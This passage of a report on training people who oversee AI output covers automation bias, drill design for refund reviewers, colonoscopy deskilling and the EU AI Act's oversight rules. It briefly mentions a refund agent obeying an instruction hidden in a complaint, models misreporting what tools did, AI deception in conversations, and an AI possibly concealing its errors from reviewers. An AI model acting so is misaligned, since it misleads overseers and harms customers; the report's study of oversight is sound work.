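In education, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found a smaller advantage for experience. It compared tutoring decisions made by tutors and by people from the survey site Prolific. When the AI's suggestion was wrong and came without an explanation, tutors got 66 per cent of the decisions wrong and the Prolific group got 75.5 per cent wrong. Some of these people would have made the same mistakes without the AI, so the figures overstate how often its suggestions caused the errors.

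### When experts can see the error and still leave it

Experts may also leave an error uncorrected when they can see the evidence against it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece, who averaged about 20 years of experience. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of its five parts were correct. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct parts, for which the fair mark was 8, and others saw one with a single correct part, for which it was 2. The researchers told half of the teachers that a colleague had given the mark and the other half that an AI system had. The teachers then gave their own mark.

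When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.39 points from the fair mark on average, and those who thought it came from an AI system ended up 1.59 points away. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased the error by 0.30 points, or 22 per cent. When the mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference. Whichever label they saw, teachers corrected generous marks less thoroughly than harsh ones and ended up about 1.9 points from the fair mark.

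This is surprising because the teachers rated the AI system as less capable and less fair than a colleague and, on average, were slightly unwilling to let AI grade. In *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, said that distrust had not made teachers more vigilant. Her explanation is that people take strictness in a machine as a sign of competence. The teachers' ratings fit that idea, but the teachers gave them after choosing their marks and may partly have been justifying their choices.

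Harsh AI marks had the largest influence on Greek teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. This conflicts with a study by Jacobs and colleagues (2021), which Puppart and Aru cite. In that study, clinicians who were not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose the treatment the AI favoured as those who were extremely familiar with it. The differences between the groups of teachers are uncertain, and neither study trained anybody. Together they give employers no good reason to assume that the staff who know most about AI will oversee it best.

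It is also unclear whether labelling advice as coming from an AI or a human matters in other professions. Sánchez mentions an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Some of what looks like automation bias may be a general reluctance to overrule a source that seems competent.

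The Greek teachers did not need to learn how to find errors, because the list of correct answers already showed them where the errors were. They needed to act on the errors they could see. A course on how language models work would probably not help with that, nor would simply warning them that AI can be wrong, which Megalokonomou also considers insufficient. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, she and her colleagues are developing a course that shows teachers when their own judgement is likely to be wrong. In *Teacher Biases and AI*, a further grading experiment that they have registered, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026) plan to compare "trained AI guidance" with untrained access to AI and with no AI. If the training is for the teachers, the experiment will include both of the groups that the first trial in Lahore lacked.

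## Which features of a drill help its lessons carry over?

The lessons of a drill are most likely to carry over if trainees practise the checks they need at work, meet varied cases and learn after each decision what evidence they overlooked. Pooled studies of debriefing and of training that encourages errors support parts of this claim. But those studies come mainly from software courses, medical training and team exercises, so applying their findings to people who check AI output relies partly on analogy.

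### Why practice sometimes transfers

In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth argued that practice at one task helps with another only as far as the two share elements. For someone supervising an AI, the important elements are the checks she makes. That would explain why the Berlin students who had practised on missed alarms got no better at checking diagnoses.

The elements that a drill shares with the real work can also be more abstract. A rule such as "find the record that could prove this proposal wrong" applies to errors that no drill has included. But the trainee has to recognise when to use it, and she gets little practice at that if ten cases in a row need the same check.

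Practice scores can be a misleading guide to how well lessons carry over. *Effectiveness of Error Management Training* (Keith and Frese, 2008) describes an experiment by Shea and Morgan (1979) in which people learnt three simple movement tasks, either one at a time or in random order. Those who learnt them one at a time did better during practice, but those who learnt them in random order did better on a new task afterwards. In Landman's study, airline pilots also coped better with a new emergency after unpredictable practice.

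Feedback helps most when it identifies the sign that the trainee missed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, describes nurses who could tell that a newborn was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests confirmed it. The nurses could not explain how at first, but researchers identified the signs they had used by asking about particular incidents. A few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers then created a course to teach these signs to new nurses. If a new nurse hears only that she missed an infection, she may just become more anxious about every baby. Learning which sign she missed lets her look for it next time.

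### When experience makes judgement reliable

Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein studied firefighters and other experts whose intuitions were often right. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert, but they settled on two conditions:

1. The environment has regular cues, meaning stable relationships between signs that a person could observe and what happens next.
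2. The person has had enough opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with rapid and unambiguous feedback.

An experienced fire commander can meet both conditions when she judges whether a building is about to collapse. Long-term political forecasts fail the first condition, so practice does not make experts good at them. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

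A person's confidence does not show whether she has met the conditions. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman felt sure he could predict which candidates would make good officers. Statistics from the officer school showed that his unit's assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about each new candidate.

A person can also be expert at only part of a job. Kahneman and Klein give the example of auditors, who may be expert at checking hard data such as unpaid invoices but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Someone who reviews AI output could similarly be good at finding wrong totals but poor at noticing an invented explanation.

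### Does reviewing AI output meet the conditions?

Only some errors in AI output leave reliable cues that a reviewer can learn to spot. A refund that exceeds the customer's payment is clear from the payment record, but an invented reason may leave no cue if the reviewer has nothing to compare it with. The cues can also change when the developer updates the model. For example, a reviewer who learnt to spot invented facts by their clumsy wording will miss them once a new version writes well.

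The second condition is usually not met, because reviewers seldom learn which of their decisions were wrong, and the feedback they do get can mislead them. Kahneman and Klein call environments where feedback misleads people "wicked". Their example is an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He felt each patient's tongue to confirm it, without washing his hands in between, and so spread the disease he had predicted.

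Refund staff face a milder version of the same problem. Customers who don't get money they are owed will complain, but few report receiving too much. A reviewer who learns only from complaints will conclude that she rejects too many refunds, and will probably become more lenient no matter how many she wrongly approves.

A drill can supply the missing feedback, but it can't add cues that the AI's output and the records lack. Before paying for a drill, an employer should test whether a few experienced reviewers can find the errors when given plenty of time and every available record. If they can't, better records would help more than training.

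### Encouraging trainees to make errors

Meta-analyses usually report the benefit of training as a number of standard deviations, called d. If d is 0.5, the average trained person does better than about 69 per cent of the comparison group.

Keith and Frese reviewed 24 studies of error management training, with 2,183 participants in total. The training resembled the electronics apprentices' error training. Trainers encouraged trainees with statements such as "The more errors you make, the more you learn!" The comparison groups followed step-by-step instructions or explored without this encouragement.

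| Comparison | Benefit (d) |
|---|---|
| All studies | 0.44 |
| Performance measured after training | 0.56 |
| Tasks like those in training | 0.20 |
| Tasks that needed new solutions | 0.80 |
| Compared with exploration without encouragement | 0.19 |

Studies that measured performance during training found no significant benefit, so a manager judging the course by its practice scores would have seen little reason to keep it.

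The benefit on new tasks is the most relevant to overseers, who will meet errors that their drills didn't include. But 21 of the 24 studies taught software or database skills, and trainees learnt from their own mistakes, while an overseer has to find mistakes made by an AI.

A study of firefighters by Joung and colleagues (2006) is closer to oversight. Keith and Frese describe it but did not pool it with the others. One group studied stories in which the officer in charge made mistakes, such as underestimating the resources needed, and another studied success stories. The first group then identified more problems in new scenarios. This is encouraging for drills in which people review errors made by another person or a machine, although trainees can also find more problems by becoming more critical of everything.

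### What a debrief adds

In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) counted a discussion as a debrief only if participants worked out lessons for themselves, the purpose was learning and not appraisal, the discussion concerned specific events, and the information came from more than one source.

Across 46 samples, debriefs improved performance by 0.67 of a standard deviation, or 0.54 without three unusually favourable results. The average debrief took only 18 minutes. The benefit was smaller in studies with objective measures (0.58) than in studies that relied on ratings (1.07). A newer meta-analysis of 61 studies, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021), found a benefit of 0.79.

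Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also describe their result as a 25 per cent improvement, a figure that Muñoz (2022) and others repeat. The figure appears to be a rise in percentile rank. On a bell curve, a benefit of 0.67 standard deviations moves the average person from the 50th percentile of the control group to about the 75th. It does not mean that debriefed staff make 25 per cent fewer errors.

Debriefs had a benefit of 0.75 with a facilitator and 0.25 without one. But only two samples had no facilitator, and excluding the three unusual results narrows the gap to 0.53 against 0.25. Video and similar aids made almost no difference. Many of the studies did not assign people at random, so groups that held debriefs may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their performance.

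### From test scores to patients

Medicine has the largest body of evidence on simulation. *Technology-Enhanced Simulation for Health Professions Education* (Cook, Hatala and colleagues, 2011) pooled 609 studies, with 35,226 trainees, that compared simulation with no training.

| What the studies measured | Studies | Benefit (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge tests | 118 | 1.20 |
| Skill in a test: time taken | 210 | 1.14 |
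| Skill in a test: technique | 426 | 1.09 |
| Skill in a test: quality of the result | 54 | 1.18 |
| Time taken with real patients | 20 | 0.79 |
| Other behaviour with real patients | 50 | 0.81 |
| Effects on patients, such as complications | 32 | 0.50 |

The benefit is smaller for outcomes closer to the patient. Mostly different studies measured each outcome, and a patient's recovery depends on much besides one trainee's skill, so we can't conclude that trainees lose more than half of what they learn when they move from the classroom to the ward. Still, a benefit of 0.50 for patients is better evidence than most safety training has.

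These figures probably exaggerate what simulation achieves. Two-thirds of the studies had no control group and compared trainees before and after training. In the 16 randomised studies of knowledge, the benefit was 0.63, about half the overall figure. Most of the skill tests also used the same simulator as the training, and only 14 to 28 per cent of the skill measures, depending on the type, came from a different simulation.

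Cook and colleagues found no consistent sign that feedback, a range of difficulty or other design features made simulation more effective. This is weak evidence that those features don't help, because the studies differed in many other ways and the reviewers often disagreed about which studies had the features.

Computer programs in which students question and diagnose a virtual patient look more like a drill for AI reviewers. *Technology-Based Methods for Training Counseling Skills in Behavioral Health* cites a meta-analysis of 50 studies that found large benefits compared with no training, but small or no benefits compared with simulations that used people. Programs with practice and feedback had better results than those without them.

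Realistic equipment seems to matter less. *Effectiveness and implementation of simulation training in obstetric and gynecological surgery education*, a newer meta-analysis, compared simulation with conventional teaching in 27 studies. Virtual-reality simulators improved skill scores by 0.89 and simple box trainers by 0.71, a difference that was not statistically significant. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress in educational theory and translational implementation of simulation-based education*, likewise advise teachers to put reproducing the task's demands ahead of reproducing its appearance. They still consider the evidence that simulation affects outcomes such as survival suggestive and uncertain.

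Workplace training may carry over less well than its average benefits suggest. *Effectiveness of Training in Organizations* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 2003) found average effect sizes of 0.63 for learning and 0.62 for behaviour at work. But Grossman (2011) points out that the benefit fell substantially when Arthur and colleagues compared learning with later behaviour. The two averages may therefore be nearly equal because they come from different courses, and companies may be more likely to follow up the courses they expect to succeed.

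### A drill for staff who approve refunds

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to read complaints, look up orders and propose refunds. Staff spend about 90 seconds on each proposal before approving, changing or rejecting it. An audit suggests that 2 per cent of the proposals are wrong and that staff miss half of those.

The drill uses 60 recorded proposals, of which 15 are wrong. There are three examples of each of these errors, in random order among the correct proposals:

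| Error | Example | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount | The agent refunds £80 for headphones that cost £60 after a voucher | Payment record |
| Repeated refund | The agent refunds an order that the shop refunded last week | Refund history |
| Misapplied rule | The agent accepts a return after 45 days when the limit is 30 | Delivery date and returns policy |
| False reason | The agent reports a lost parcel, but the customer signed for it | Courier's tracking page |
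| Wrong refusal | The agent refuses to refund a vase that arrived broken | Customer's photograph |

Some correct proposals should look odd. For example, a refund may exceed the item's price because the shop also owes the customer for return postage. Without such cases, trainees could score well by rejecting anything unusual.

A quarter of the proposals are wrong, which gives trainees enough errors to learn from in one session. The instructor tells them that errors are much rarer at work.

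Trainees use their normal screen, with the usual records and 90 seconds to decide, and the software logs which records they open. After each decision, it shows the trainee whether the proposal was right, which record was needed to judge it and whether she opened that record. If she approved an £80 refund for the headphones without opening the payment record, she learns that she skipped a check. If she opened the record but misread it, she sees the £60 payment beside the £80 refund. She gets equally specific feedback after rejecting a correct refund.

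The session ends with a 20-minute debrief in groups of five, led by a facilitator who has the logs. Each trainee explains one error she missed and one correct refund she rejected, if she did either. A trainee may admit that she saw the £60 but assumed the agent knew better, which the logs would not show. The group then looks for a rule that covers several of its mistakes, such as checking the agent's reason against a record the agent did not write. Managers do not see anyone's score.

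Some of these choices have much better support than others:

| Choice | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Practising on errors as well as hearing about them | Evidence from small experiments with diagnostic aids |
| Including several kinds of error | The same experiments, in which the benefit was mostly limited to the kind practised |
| Mixing the cases | Evidence from movement tasks and pilots, applied by analogy |
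| Copying the checks and time limit but not the office | Analogy with medical simulation |
| Showing which record the trainee missed | Kahneman and Klein's conditions and evidence from virtual patients, applied by analogy |
| Holding a debrief | Good evidence from other kinds of work |
| Using a facilitator | Weak evidence, with only two samples for comparison |
| Making a quarter of the cases wrong | A practical guess |
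| Including correct cases that look odd | Reasoning from signal detection theory |

### Testing the drill on new errors

To find out whether the drill works, the shop randomly assigns staff to take it before or after the test. Those who wait spend the same time on ordinary product training and read a page that describes the five kinds of error. The shop tells everyone that it sometimes plants errors, but not when it does so.

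Six weeks later, long enough for much of a newly learnt skill to fade, the shop plants one error in each person's normal queue, of a kind that the drill did not include. The agent might send the refund to a card that did not pay for the order, confuse euros with pounds, or obey an instruction that a customer hid in a complaint. The shop uses each kind equally often in both groups and blocks the refund if anyone approves it.

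Suppose the shop wants to be able to detect a fall in missed errors from 50 per cent in the control group to 30 per cent in the drilled group. The number of people it needs in each group is approximately:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 90

The value 1.96 corresponds to 5 per cent significance, so a useless drill would appear to make a difference, for better or worse, only one time in 20. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power, so the trial would detect a real fall of this size four times out of five. The second bracket reflects how much the results vary by chance. If 15 per cent of staff might leave before the test, the shop would need to start with about 106 in each group.

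Most of the experiments on failure exposure were far smaller. With 12 people in each group, a trial would detect this fall only about one time in six. Detecting a smaller benefit, such as a fall from 50 to 40 per cent, would take many more people, about 385 in each group.

A shop with fewer staff could plant four errors per person. One person's results tend to resemble each other, so four of them give less information than four independent results. If the correlation between them is 0.2, they give about as much as 2.5 independent results, and the shop needs about 36 people in each group. However, someone who catches the first planted error may guess that they are being tested and look harder for the rest.

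The shop also needs to check how many of the refunds that staff reject during the test period were correct. If 20 of 1,000 proposals are errors and the miss rate falls from 50 to 30 per cent, staff catch four more errors. But if they also reject one percentage point more of the 980 correct proposals, about ten more customers will get a wrong decision.

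## Can drills prepare people for unfamiliar errors and more capable systems?

An organisation can test its staff on errors that the drill left out, but only on errors that someone there has thought of. Real systems also fail in ways that nobody has thought of, and an AI system may fail differently after an update. Drills can still help with such failures if people practise checks that expose more than one kind of error. They are of little use when the overseer cannot check an answer, which will happen more often as AI systems become more capable than their supervisors.

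### Faults that nobody foresaw

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a plant can make its operators' job harder. Applied to training, her argument has five steps:

1. Engineers automate a plant partly because they think operators are unreliable, but they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify.
2. The operator keeps the remaining tasks. In particular, she has to take over when something happens that the automatic system can't handle.
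3. Taking over requires more skill than normal running, because a faulty process needs unusual actions. But she now has less skill, because she rarely controls the process herself.
4. Practice in a simulator could restore some of the skill, but a simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody knows about. Its designers may not even know how the plant would behave in some of the faults they can predict.
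5. Practising specific responses therefore can't prepare her for the unforeseen events that she is there to handle.

An operator who takes over suddenly also knows too little about the plant's current state. Bainbridge mentions operators of manually controlled plants who came in up to half an hour early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but in an emergency there is no time for that. Written procedures can't cover every possibility either. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

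She proposed teaching general strategies. An instructor can stage a rare fault that the trainee does not know about, so that the trainee practises working out what is wrong from existing knowledge of the plant.

Tests of this idea have had mixed results. The six general rules that Sauer and colleagues taught trainee operators helped them diagnose new faults. The researchers also describe two earlier experiments with such rules. In one, by Volpert and colleagues (1984), people who learnt the rules ran a simulated bread factory better than a control group, apparently because they looked at the critical readings more often. In the other, by Schoppek (1997), people worked more systematically on a simulated manufacturing task but did not control it better. The five-step strategy that van Leeuwen taught private pilots produced no significant improvement.

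Most of the new faults in Sauer and colleagues' experiment were also similar in kind to the practised ones. Two were closer to what Bainbridge had in mind, because the trainees could not repair them or control them in the obvious way. For example, a trainee who could not switch on the cooler had to lower the temperature by letting in more cold nitrogen. On these two faults, the trainees with the rules kept the cabin within its limits less of the time than the control group.

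Experiments can only test faults that researchers have thought of. This is a smaller limitation than it seems, because a trainee has to reason in much the same way whether a fault is new to her or new to everybody. But engineers choose instruments and alarms with known faults in mind, so a fault that nobody foresaw is probably harder to diagnose than any in these experiments.

Bainbridge's argument implies that drills have limits, but they can still help. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. The limits are also less serious for many people who check AI output. A plant keeps its operators largely for rare emergencies, whereas most of the errors that reach a refund reviewer are probably familiar, such as a wrong amount.

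### Errors that change with each version

The supplier of an AI system may replace the model several times a year, whereas a chemical plant may use the same pumps for twenty years. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn that these systems develop new, unanticipated kinds of failure. They cite research by Yin and colleagues in which improving models' reasoning worsened "tool hallucination", where a model invents a software tool or misreports what a real one did. A version that is better overall can therefore make one kind of error more often.

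Users may be slow to notice when an AI system starts making different errors. Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in 2019 that an update can make a system more accurate and still make its users' decisions worse, because the new version may fail on cases where they had learnt to trust the old one. They did not study drills, but people who have practised on an old version could also trust the new one in cases where it fails.

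Suppose the refund drill raises the share of errors that staff catch from 50 to 80 per cent for the kinds they practised, but leaves it at 50 per cent for other kinds. If the practised kinds make up 90 per cent of the agent's errors, staff will catch 77 per cent of all errors. If an update reduces the practised kinds to 30 per cent of errors, staff will catch only 59 per cent. The drill's benefit falls from 27 percentage points to 9, even though staff have kept the skills they learned. The drill could even do harm if staff take the absence of a familiar error as a sign that a proposal is correct. People who had practised only on missed faults may have made a similar mistake with wrong diagnoses.

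How quickly a lesson goes out of date depends on what people learnt. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced programmers who treat an AI agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts may work with one version of an agent and fail with the next. But checking a refund against the payment record should work with any version, as long as the record is independent of the agent.

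The shop should therefore concentrate on checks of that kind and regularly replace its practice cases with errors from recent audits. It can't replace them on the day of an update, because it doesn't yet know how the new version fails. For the first few weeks, it would probably be more useful for experienced staff to audit a sample of proposals thoroughly than to repeat the old drill. Drills can still be worthwhile when errors change, but the shop has to keep paying for new ones instead of running a single course.

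### Skills that people stop using

When an AI system takes over a task, its overseer may also lose the skill she needs to check its work. Researchers have looked for this loss in two studies of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The AI marks suspected growths on the screen as the doctor works.

The first study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction, excluding the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived. The 19 doctors had each performed more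 than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The second study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after having used it |
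|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In Poland, detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of the original rate. In Norway, neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first and third phases.

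The Polish result is uncertain because the researchers could not assign doctors to work with or without AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the fall in detection, but the reason for the examination was unknown for 37 per cent of patients, so the two groups may have differed in unrecorded ways. The doctors may also have hurried because they were busier, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking.

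The detection rate with AI also raises doubts. In randomised trials, AI has raised adenoma detection by about eight percentage points on average, yet the Polish doctors found adenomas slightly less often with AI than they had without it a few months earlier. Fewer of the later patients may have had adenomas. Another possibility, suggested by Budzyń and colleagues, is that using AI makes doctors worse without it, so the trials exaggerate its benefit by comparing it with doctors whose skills have already declined. Their data can't show which explanation is right.

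The fall was also very uneven. Detection fell by 15.1 points among the five female doctors and by 2.9 points among the 14 men, which could easily be due to chance. If each group had kept its earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, roughly two-thirds of them examined by the five women. The centres with the highest rates before AI fell the most, as we would expect if some of those rates had been high by chance. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

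Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) reports that Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Sánchez describes the finding as an early signal that does not show a lasting loss of skill. In a published reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and two of his co-authors call it "hypothesis-generating".

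The Norwegian study does not refute the Polish finding. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so a temporary effect could have worn off. The Norwegian study also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, and the Polish decline may have been in detecting those. With only six experienced doctors, it can't rule out a fall in detection from 28 to about 23 per cent. Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI did not decline over three years. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this result reassuring, but doctors may improve for other reasons over that time, which could hide a loss of skill.

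If the loss is real, it is a reason to practise more without AI, rather than in drills where people check an AI's proposals. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study, recommend regular "AI-off practice", either in routine work or in a simulator. They also want hospitals to measure doctors' performance with and without AI separately. They do not report a trial of such practice. If AI does help, patients examined with it switched off lose the benefit. Using recorded examinations would avoid that, but doctors couldn't practise moving the camera.

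AI-off practice may matter most for people who have never done the work without AI. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Plant trainees lost much of a new skill within weeks, and someone who has always worked with AI may never acquire such a skill. The less experienced Norwegian doctors became no worse, which is somewhat reassuring, but they had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the study.

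### When the system is better than its overseer

Bainbridge also saw a problem that practice can't easily solve. If a company uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough, the person who monitors it has what she called "an impossible task", because they can't tell whether to accept the computer's decision or their own when the two differ.

People can sometimes supervise a system more capable than they are, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A reviewer who could never have found an obscure court ruling can still look up whether it exists. Sánchez suggests that this explains why AI helps doctors more with some tasks than with others. A doctor can look at a spot that AI marks on a scan, but checking a diagnosis it proposes takes much the same reasoning as making one. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not measurably help doctors,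 yet GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, well above the doctors with or without it. The doctors evidently did not make full use of a system that was better than they were, and a drill that showed them only its errors might lead them to use it even less well.

Another possibility is to give overseers an AI assistant. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) built on a 2025 study by Rishub Jain, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues, in which people checked the facts in AI output. Using the AI's rating when it was confident and the human rating otherwise was more accurate than using either alone. An AI assistant's help made people more accurate still. Showing them the assistant's verdict and explanation led them to rely on it too much, and showing only search results and evidence worked better.

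Xu and colleagues tried similar methods on a wider range of tasks, including general knowledge, long documents and spotting deception. More than 420 people recruited online answered questions that GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, had also answered. On the main test set, the AI got 68.9 per cent of the questions right, while the majority vote of the people who answered each question was right 49.9 per cent of the time. Letting the majority overrule the AI whenever the two disagreed would therefore have lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points.

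The AI got about 31 per cent of the questions wrong. The majority was right on fewer than a third of those, or 8.9 per cent of all the questions. The best combination of human and AI answers scored 69.3 per cent, barely more than the AI alone. These figures show that there may be little room for people to improve on a better system. They don't set a firm limit on oversight, because a person can sometimes recognise a wrong answer without knowing the right one.

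The researchers then helped people with the questions on which the AI was least confident. One method showed them the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Overall accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, about the same as the AI's own 37.7. People improved by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly, and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on those it had got wrong. The test had only 122 questions, so it could have missed a modest benefit, but most of the improvement evidently came from accepting correct answers. People also tended to favour the first answer they saw, even when the second was right.

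Another method had the AI split each question into smaller ones and pass the ones it was unsure about to people. This helped with some tasks but not with spotting deception. For example, when given a conversation about gardening, the AI asked about the gardening rather than whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. A drill could teach overseers to check for suspicious behaviour themselves, whatever the assistant suggests. Among the signs of deception, people were better at spotting social manipulation and the AI was better at spotting technical threats, so people may still help even where the AI is more accurate overall.

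None of these people had training or were experts in the subjects, so the experiment does not show whether human judges improve with practice. Other evidence suggests that expertise in the task helps. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners, but they had read mammograms for years, which is very different from spending an afternoon judging AI answers.

For some tasks, nobody could build a drill, because an instructor needs to know which answers are wrong before she can tell trainees what they missed. She can train laypeople on questions that experts can answer, but it is uncertain whether what they learn would carry over to questions that experts can't answer. If a reviewer has no evidence that separates right answers from wrong ones, a drill can only change how many answers she accepts. An AI system might also conceal its errors, which would remove the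 evidence that reviewers learned to look for.

In such cases the objection is right that drills can't improve the overseer's judgement of the answer. They can still teach her to recognise when she can't check something, and to stop the system or ask for help. Whether drills can do more depends on how developers build the system. Bainbridge thought that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by a method and at a speed that people can follow, even if that is less efficient. An overseer could then practise checking the individual steps, which may be within her ability even when the whole task is not.

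## What practice do laws and organisations ask of AI overseers?

The European Union's AI Act will require overseers of high-risk AI systems to have suitable training, but its articles on oversight, training and AI literacy don't require them to practise in a simulator or pass a test. Reactor operators in the United States have to take an operating test every year. The AI exercises described below, which researchers and commentators have proposed or run, mostly check whether an organisation can stop its systems or find its records, and they reveal little about how well people judge an AI's output.

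### The AI Act's rules on overseers

The Act divides its duties between providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them at work. Its detailed rules on oversight cover only high-risk systems. Some of these are high-risk because of what they do, for example in employment, education or law enforcement, and others because they belong to a product that safety law already covers. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026, with these effects on the three articles that matter most to overseers:

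| Provision | Who must act | What they must do | Effect of the amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Take measures to support their staff's AI literacy | Weaker wording, no delay |
| Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Same wording, later start |
| Article 26(2) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Same wording, later start |

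Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. A tool that detects bleeding in CT scans would probably fall under the later date. The EU postponed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, a provider must supply its system in a form that lets overseers understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The form must also let them "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows no change to these requirements.

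*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of the Act's mention of automation bias. Awareness of the bias looks weak as a safety measure, since explaining it to students in Skitka's study did not reduce their omission errors.

Article 26(2) is more demanding because it requires actual competence. But it doesn't define how much training is "necessary", and none of the three articles mentions a simulator, a pass mark or a repeat test.

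A provider could still make practice compulsory for its customers. Article 14 lets the provider choose oversight measures for deployers to carry out. The provider must describe these in the instructions for use, which Article 26 obliges deployers to follow. The company that sells the CT tool could therefore probably require radiologists to judge 50 recorded scans before using the tool. It would also have some of the material for the drill, since the instructions must state the tool's accuracy and any known circumstances in which it may endanger people. However, a demanding course makes a product harder to sell, so I don't expect many providers to insist on one.

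Article 4 used to require organisations to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Now they have to support its development but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. According to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and especially burdened smaller ones. Mondaq's legal briefing *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) takes the new wording to mean that organisations should document their training but need not certify anyone's competence.

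That is understandable for a rule that also covers a small shop with a chatbot. But it means an organisation can probably comply by recording who attended a lecture. General explanations of AI have had poor results in trials. The European Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and these could recommend practice on real outputs with feedback.

The amendment also created a possible gap for people who work with AI-controlled machines. It took machinery out of the direct scope of the Act's high-risk rules, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. The amending law's list of requirements to carry over includes Article 14 but not Article 26, which requires deployers to use competent and trained overseers. Other workplace safety laws may fill the gap.

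### What researchers say about training

Researchers on human oversight agree that overseers need training, but they treat it as one condition among several. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a summer 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, Germany, where computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers discussed how to make oversight work. It lists training alongside workload, motivation, cognitive biases and collaboration, and also considers system design, available time and whether people know their duties.

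In one talk, Markus Langer and Sarah Sterz argued that an overseer is effective only if she has enough control over the system, can find out what she needs to know about the situation, and has intentions that fit the role. A drill mainly helps with the second, by teaching her where to look, and won't help much if her bonus depends on how many cases she approves per hour.

Another speaker, the lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, asked when oversight is effective enough and how technical standards could clarify the legal duties. Until standards or courts settle this, a deployer can't be sure whether an hour's lecture satisfies Article 26(2).

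The framework by Gaube and colleagues, which came out of the same seminar, states that organisations must explicitly appoint overseers and train them for the role. It distinguishes three ways in which oversight can reduce harm, in increasing order of difficulty:

1. The overseer takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits.
2. She finds wrong outputs and decides whether to override them.
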